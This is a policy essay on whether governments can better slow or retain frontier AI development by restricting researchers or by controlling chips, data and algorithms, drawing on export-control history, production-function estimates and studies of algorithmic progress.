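# Controlling AI researchers or controlling AI technology: what governments can do about AGI

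## The inputs to advanced AI and what makes one controllable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs nearly all cognitive work at about human level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build one. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A government that wants to slow this work, keep it within its borders or keep it from a rival can act on the people who do the research, or on the technology: chips, data, algorithms and finished models.

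Within a few weeks in 2026, China restricted AI researchers and the United States restricted AI technology. In May, Chinese agencies began requiring leading AI experts at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In June, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, as Chow reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). The department lifted the order before the end of the month. Which kind of control serves a government better depends on what it wants and on how easily it can find, withhold and measure what it chooses to control.

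### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers make one by running a large body of text, code and images through a program that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This requires data, algorithms (the design of the model and the recipe for training it) and compute (computing power from specialised chips). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts these as the three technical inputs and lists human talent as a "secondary input". That label is a little misleading, because people write the algorithms, design the chips and prepare the data. A government that controls researchers therefore also affects the other three inputs, though with a delay.

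Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. By the count Sastry and colleagues use, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chips improved far more slowly, and companies made up the difference by buying more of them. Researchers can also reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors had about as much data and compute as other people already had.

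Developers can also improve a system after training the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), a position paper, lists three ways: spending more compute each time the model answers, wrapping the model in software that helps it act, and giving it access to restricted assets. These gains still depend mostly on chips, data and talented people, but a rule that covers only training runs will miss them.

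Some of what researchers know ends up in papers and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people carry with them and pass on by working together. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". The best evidence for its importance comes from nuclear weapons. Iranian engineers had everything they needed to build centrifuges, but the machines kept destroying themselves. According to Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, this happened because technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor. Dennis recounts that when the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the designers there had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests still fizzled.

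The Iranians did work out the gloves, though, and Livermore went on to build weapons. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often, costs more and takes longer, but probably doesn't stop. Know-how can also stop depending on particular people. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

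Evidence from AI laboratories is thinner. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) describes how staff learn what a model can do by watching it succeed and fail in ways they did not expect. This does not tell us how many months a company would lose if those staff left. AI may also replace some research skill, as machines have replaced some manual skill. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that a language model can learn from experts' decisions and put into words what the experts cannot. If that works for AI research, a government would secure less of the know-how by retaining its experts.

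### Five aims that are easy to confuse

Talk of "controlling AI" covers at least five different aims:

- Denying a rival the capability. US limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China are the best-known attempt.
- Retaining an advantage at home, which is the apparent purpose of China's travel approvals.
- Halting a line of work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with this aim. Its Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
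- Steering the work, for instance by giving cheap compute to researchers who build defences against misuse.
- Gaining sight of it. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report where their large computing clusters were and how much power they had.

A measure that serves one goal can be useless for another. An exit ban may keep an expert in the country, but it does not stop the expert's research.

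Retaining researchers does not by itself deny their expertise to other states, as the end of the Cold War shows. The United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, for fear that states such as Libya or North Korea would recruit them. Carrigan found that this exodus never happened, even though the job programmes made slow progress. States that wanted a bomb almost never hired foreigners for the important work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, which drew little scrutiny because monitoring had focused on scientists leaving Russia.

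*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that governments have so far used compute controls mostly to keep AI from adversaries, and that the limits of these controls become plainer when governments try to regulate domestic companies. An official can block a sale to a foreign buyer simply by refusing a licence, but to regulate a domestic company that already lawfully owns its chips, the official has to know what the company is doing with them.

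The aims sometimes conflict, because security that keeps a rival from stealing a method also keeps the rival from checking that a promised halt is real. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether strong security at AI companies might be bad because it restricts what other countries can see.

### Six tests for a lever

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs because it has four properties.

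Compute is detectable. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A government can find buildings like that, but it can't tell from that alone what the computers inside are doing. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip that is busy with one job is unavailable for another, whereas anyone can copy a downloaded paper for free. Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces.

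These properties determine whether a government could get hold of an input. Comparing people with technology requires two more tests, which are whether the law allows the measure and how easily the target can replace what it loses. Even perfect enforcement achieves little against someone with a good substitute. In the table, the ratings from "high" to "low" are those of Sastry and colleagues, and the last two columns are additions to their scheme.

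| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply | Does the law allow control? | Can the target replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High | Yes, through export licences | Slowly, though better algorithms stretch the supply |
| People | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Broadly in China, narrowly in liberal democracies | Most of them; the best only over years |
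| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | For secrets, more than for published work | Often, by rediscovery or by hiring |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | In part, through privacy and copyright law | Often, with other or machine-made data |

The ratings are judgements, and compute's top rating on every criterion deserves some suspicion. Sastry and colleagues admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases them towards finding compute important. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarise the same work in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, where they add that several co-authors worked at OpenAI and call suspicion for that reason "healthy".

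Chips still do well on the two extra tests. Export law has long covered physical goods, and a country that loses access to the best chips cannot quickly build its own industry. But chip controls are weakened because the same capability takes less compute every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to scale also diminish, so limits on total compute may not keep frontier capability from spreading. Heim and colleagues reply, in effect, that as long as more compute still buys a better model, the few actors with the most compute will stay ahead. Both can be right, and chip controls look better for preserving a lead than for keeping everyone below a fixed level of capability.

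A government can find many AI researchers through their employers, publications and passports, and can stop some at the border, but ranking them is harder. Citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field, and nothing directly measures a person's contribution to a model. In China's system, for example, it was unclear whether seniority or role decided who needed permission to travel, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

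Laws differ more between countries for people than for any other input. Sastry and colleagues write that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly limit what a government may do to control talent, leaving it mainly with visas and funding for research and education. Chinese law gives officials much more power to restrict people, including through exit-ban rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Companies can use confidentiality agreements and trade secret law to protect specific information, but, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, these do not stop general expertise from moving when a researcher changes jobs.

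The nuclear record suggests that how easily a country can replace lost researchers depends on who they are. Dennis reports that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 weapons designers with full judgement of their craft, and that each took roughly ten years to train, so losing a handful of them hurts. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if a country stopped training successors altogether, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. That argument matters for anyone who wants to halt AI research for decades, but is of little use to a government that wants to hold a rival back for a year.

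Algorithms get the lowest rating for excludability, which is fair for published methods. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But companies now keep many of their best methods secret, as Barnett and Scher observe, and the rating seems too low for a method that only a few dozen employees know. Employees who leave can still take that knowledge with them, so controlling a secret algorithm also means controlling the people who know it.

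Data is probably the least useful of the four inputs for controlling AI. It has many sources, copying it costs almost nothing, and developers have invested heavily in ways to generate training data with less human work.

### How many people matter

Controlling researchers is more practical if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which governments would interview researchers and track where they work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that a much smaller group, likely in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

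All of these estimates are rough. For the 5,000, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. The total was 2,708, which they nearly doubled to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. Each company decides for itself whom to credit, so the lists are not really comparable. The estimate of "hundreds" has even less evidence behind it. The only figure they cite for it is from an interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". That is one manager's hiring standard, and somebody who falls short of it could still be very useful to a rival. The estimate of millions rests on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where opening an account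 takes no skill.

The estimates range from a few hundred people to tens of millions, and which one is relevant depends on the government's aim. A government that wants to retain its best people might need a list of only several hundred, if it could identify them. A government that wants to halt research has to consider far more people, because Scher and colleagues concede that a project on an alternative approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

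Most writing on AI governance focuses on chips instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals increasingly aim to regulate compute, for much the same reasons Sastry and colleagues gave. Barnett and Scher name compute and security as the usual levers and list human expertise among the neglected ones, calling it a "critical node". Their open questions include whether immigration law could draw experts into cooperating countries, and what has persuaded scientists to avoid certain research in the past. They also allow that AI may at some point make the human experts largely obsolete, in which case a government that had built its policy around them would be controlling the wrong input.

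## How much AI progress depends on people and how much on chips

A government choosing between controls on researchers and controls on chips would like to know how much losing some of either would slow research. Nobody has tested this on AI companies. The closest thing to an experiment comes from the universities of Nazi Germany, where the regime dismissed scientists and wartime bombing later destroyed buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German and Austrian departments that lost scientists with departments that lost buildings.

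Losing 10% of its human capital lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its physical capital lowered it by 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but the dismissals did lasting damage. Dismissing a star did far more harm than dismissing an ordinary scientist, because the department also lost the successful scientists the star would have attracted.

University buildings are a poor stand-in for chips, so this is weak evidence that people matter much more than chips. A mathematician can work in a borrowed room, and science in the 1930s and 1940s depended less on expensive equipment than it does now. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised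 equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output. Compute is closer to that equipment than to a lecture hall. A bombed department could also rebuild, whereas a company under an export ban can't simply order the same chips again, so we can learn little from the quick recovery after the bombing about a ban that stays in force.

The evidence on star researchers is stronger, but mixed. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly, and found a lasting 5–8% fall in their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a leading life scientist died, collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published markedly more. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, which puts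 the number of deaths at 452, the newcomers more than made up for the loss, and the affected subfields grew by about 7%.

So a government that deprives a rival country of a leading researcher may hurt one laboratory and make room for others. It is hard to judge how much of this applies to AI companies. An outsider in biology could move into a dead scientist's field with a grant and a laboratory, but a newcomer to frontier AI needs a very large computing cluster. When a scientist dies, everyone loses their tacit knowledge, whereas a researcher who changes employers takes it to a competitor. These studies also all measure academic output, and AI companies publish less and less of their research.

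AI researchers used to rate talent above compute. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 of them in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would have hired people first, and about a fifth would have bought compute. CSET concluded that talent was in some ways more important than compute.

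But two-thirds of the survey's respondents worked at universities, and the heaviest users of compute worried more about getting enough of it. Frontier companies resemble those heavy users. CSET's May 2023 event notice, *How important is compute to the future of AI*, still described growth in the largest models' computing needs as slowing. But companies have kept buying chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

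### Trading chips for researchers

When a company loses chips, its researchers can partly compensate by planning experiments more carefully. When it loses researchers, it can run more experiments with less thought behind each one. Economists describe such trades with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one is:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

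Y is research effort, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour. The weight on compute is a, which lies between 0 and 1. r determines how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). Chips and researchers are substitutes if this elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case extra researchers are of little use without extra chips.

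Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights (a = 0.5), and a government cuts one of them by 90%. If the elasticity is 2.5, r is 0.6. Since 0.1 to the power 0.6 is about 0.25, the sum inside the brackets is about 0.63, and research effort falls to about 46% of its former level. If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L, and effort falls to about 32%. If the elasticity is near 0, the scarcer input limits effort, which falls to about 10%.

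If chips and people have equal weights, it makes no difference which the government takes. Arguments about elasticity often overlook this, because elasticity determines how much a cut slows progress, not which cut slows it more. That depends on the weights, and there is little evidence on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If research costs were split the same way, with compute making up the rest, the weight on compute, a, would be about two-thirds.

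| Elasticity | Equal weights: either input cut by 90% | Two-thirds weight on compute: chips cut by 90% | Two-thirds weight on compute: researchers cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 46% | 32% | 62% |
| 1 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Near 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On these numbers, the chip cut does more damage, unless the elasticity is close to 0, in which case either cut does severe damage. The formula also counts only the chips used for research, but a company needs chips to train its finished models too.

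The formula overstates the effect of cutting labour in one way, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Losing half of the effort may therefore reduce progress by less than half. But the formula also understates the effect, because it treats all researchers as alike and a government would try to take the best ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, and Waldinger's result on star scientists is consistent with this.

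### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of the elasticity for frontier AI companies. They assumed that a company does its research as cheaply as it can, so it uses more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company responds with 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, but it fell to −0.10 when they changed their assumption about what researchers need from chips.

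In the baseline model, research progress depends on the total amount of research compute. In the alternative, it depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its frontier models, which is research compute divided by training compute (times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones). Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies shifted their spending towards it, which in the baseline looks like substitution of compute for researchers. But models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, as they would if researchers were useless without them. The alternative therefore gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory rules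 out negative values.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two, and it's hard to see how they could. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should have barely changed the estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. The alternative relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The data therefore contain no variation in experiments from which to estimate how companies trade them against staff.

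The ratio itself may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the overall estimate is unaffected, but a factor that changes from year to year would distort it, and no public data series can rule this out.

The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also shaky. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 would make the inputs complements, although the data can't distinguish 0.89 from 1. In the example with equal weights, a 90% cut would leave research effort at about 29% with an elasticity of 0.89, compared with 46% at 2.58.

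No later estimate has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and list nothing newer. The data also come from companies that were growing fast, and almost entirely from before AI systems could do much of the research labour. None of these companies lost nine-tenths of its researchers or chips, so even a precise estimate would be a risky guide to what would happen if one did.

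If the frontier-experiment version is right, cutting a company's compute need not slow its research. If a government takes 90% of a company's compute and the company shrinks its largest models in proportion, the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same. In the formula, the company then improves its methods as fast as before, though its models are smaller. Research slows only if the company keeps trying to match competitors who still have their chips. A chip ban aimed at a rival would therefore slow the rival's research more than a worldwide cap would slow everyone's.

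A company short of compute has other ways to adapt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists better extrapolation from small experiments, software that lets each experiment use less compute, and a switch to approaches that need less compute. Each would raise the elasticity over time, so a cut in compute would probably hurt most at the start.

### How fast methods improve

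A company can also wait for algorithmic progress to reduce the compute it needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated a threefold reduction each year, which was the standard figure for a while. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the usual compute would need about two years to match what the full amount can achieve today.

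Some newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on a common scale, gives a central estimate of around ninefold among frontier models, with a range from 3 to 40. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the threefold estimate, now guesses about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His figure, which he presents as a rough guess, covers both pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and the later stages that refine the model.

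Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct total progress from the individual inventions behind it and reached 2.1-fold a year for 2012–2023. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models were trained with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The gain was 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the compute would need about five years to catch up, compared with one year at Ho's rate.

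The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The low figures leave out most of what companies have learned about refining models after pretraining, and the experiment on small models could not detect methods that help only in large ones. The high figures depend on test scores, which developers can train for, and on guesses about the compute used for models whose makers no longer disclose it. The evidence supports little more than "several-fold a year at the frontier".

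Not all of this progress comes from inventing algorithms. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Those numbers come from small models, which gain the most from clean data, and according to the write-up, design work mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible. Still, much of the labour behind recent progress went into collecting, filtering and writing training data, and a government that restricts only the people who design models would miss the people who do this work.

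It is harder to separate what people contributed from what chips contributed. Companies hired more researchers and bought more compute in the same years, so an estimate that attributes all software progress to research effort may include gains that were possible only with the extra compute. Epoch AI and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* both warn that such estimates make researchers look more productive than they would be with a fixed supply of chips.

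### How much compute a new method needs

A chip ban would stop algorithmic progress as well as training if new methods came only from enormous experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers published the details. For each innovation, it adds up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and records the hardware. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight 2016-generation chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

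A quarter of the 36 techniques needed almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a technique for spreading a training run across a cluster, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that neither compute caps alone nor US export controls on rival states are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This may not hold for long, because among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is small compared with a frontier training cluster, but more than a university department usually has.

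The count also leaves out most failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have taken far more compute to find. On the other hand, the researchers in the sample had no particular reason to save compute and could probably have managed with less.

Gundlach and colleagues come close to concluding the opposite, that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had each saved less than half of the compute. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets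 of 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early form of the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more at larger scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, a good part of "algorithmic progress" since 2017 came from companies buying more chips, which increased the gains from a few old ideas.

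This is a large conclusion to draw from very small models. The largest had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude heroic. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities kept improving in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale do. The study covers methods only up to 2023, so it leaves out most work on models that reason at length before answering.

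The two results are more compatible than they look, because Barnett counted the compute used to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to benefit from one. Inventing the transformer, for example, took eight chips, but the companies that benefited most from it had tens of thousands.

Developers have to test a new method at scale before they can benefit from it. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods become useful only in larger models. Training a model on human feedback would probably have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, but it became very important for GPT-4. A laboratory that can run only small experiments will back some methods that fail at larger scale and discard others that would have succeeded.

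A chip ban therefore probably hinders a rival's researchers more in testing ideas than in coming up with them. If other companies publish results from large models, the rival can copy methods already tested at scale. If companies keep those results secret, the rival has to buy the compute or hire the people who saw the experiments.

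## Controlling chips

A government can withhold AI chips only if it has power over someone who designs, makes or houses them, and few governments do. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Most AI chips are made with one family of TSMC's manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. TSMC depends on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and two or three companies dominate that market. This memory was already scarce in late 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

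A government that controls any essential step in making AI chips can hold up the whole product, because a chip is useless if a part such as its memory is missing. The United States has Nvidia, its smaller competitor AMD, and several makers of essential chipmaking machines, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea has the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and Japan supplies machines and materials. China has no comparable hold over the most advanced chips, although it can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals, as it did in 2025. Most other governments, including those of Brazil and Indonesia, control none of these steps. They can regulate data centres in their own countries, but they can't stop anyone else from getting chips.

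The foreign direct product rule also extends US control to factories abroad. A chip made there can need a US licence if its makers used American technology, so the US can stop TSMC from making AI chips for a Chinese designer. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes two US allies, Japan and the Netherlands, as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the American controls.

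Taiwan's disputed status would complicate any treaty on chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that covers its nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States.

### Licences and checks on buyers

Export controls must specify which chips require a licence. US officials decide this partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840.

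Any export limit on chips gives companies a reason to design a chip that falls just below it. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market to satisfy earlier limits, and in April 2025 the US government banned exports of the H20 too.

An export licence achieves little if the buyer passes the chips on, so the law also makes sellers check their customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign factories to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. (Following an executive order, the rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", but it means ordinary AI.) A factory that receives an order for an advanced processor must presume that the design is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's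 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

Much of this depends on what the seller knows, which is a weakness. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026), the head of Nvidia, told the US Senate he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought would pass them on to China. Even if that is true, large numbers of chips could still end up there. A seller also has little commercial reason to investigate a good customer. Nvidia has created new compliance posts and a detection technology called Fleet Intelligence, but Huang concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

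Controls on the chip trade have a solid legal basis. States have long controlled trade in goods, and during the Cold War a Western committee called CoCom coordinated export controls against the Communist bloc that already covered semiconductors. A government would need more justification to take over chips inside its own borders. The United States could probably use eminent domain, the power to seize private property for public purposes, but it would have to compensate the owners.

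### US controls on China since 2022

The main changes have been these:

- October 2022: the Biden administration required licences for sending the most powerful AI chips, and advanced chipmaking machines, to China. Later rules changed the performance limits and added more machines.
- January 2025: the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme covering the whole world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
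- April 2025: the ban on the H20.
- December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States.
- January 2026: the Commerce Department began to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.
- November 2026: the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips in foreign data centres, required licences for five more countries, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

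As of December 2026, Chinese companies can in principle buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but they still can't lawfully buy its more advanced Blackwell chips. Few H200s have reached China. In July, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that, according to an American official, only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

Part of the reason was the Chinese government, which has its own import licences. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had a US licence for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. So China controls one point in the supply chain, its own border, and in 2026 it used that control to keep American chips out.

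Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November its interim chief executive said that it was no longer shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

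### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling probably brings more Nvidia chips into China than licensed sales do. Huang told the senators that, regrettably, he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

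Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million of them. The number is lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, or if many of the chips are newer models that draw more power and do more work. For comparison, Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 80,000 chips.

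This estimate comes from one firm, and the summary doesn't give the method or the period it covers. Even if the true figure were only 25% of the estimate, the number of restricted chips that reached China would be about four times the number Nvidia sold under license in the quarter with the best-documented licensed sales. The chips may still be less useful to China than the total suggests, because frontier training depends on how many chips a single company can connect, and a million chips scattered among many owners can't train one very large model.

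A Chinese company could also use chips without importing them, by renting them in another country. The controls applied to shipments, and a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips legally could sell computing time to a customer in Beijing. How much of this was lawful is in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the Commerce Department's assertions about earlier arrangements "contestable".

The November rule closes much of this gap by regulating the chips instead of the rental. A company now needs a licence to export chips if it knows they will go to a data centre supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,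 Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because US officials think chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a linked group of them, which is about 760 H100s. A frontier cluster has tens of thousands of chips, but 760 are enough to train a serious model. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would perform that many operations in about six and a half weeks. Real training runs are often less efficient, so it might take a few months. The rule could keep Chinese companies from renting a frontier cluster, but it doesn't stop them from renting enough chips to repeat their training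 runs of two years ago.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. These can run on the same chips as language models, so enforcing the exemption requires knowing what a customer is using its chips for, which can't be determined from an export licence alone.

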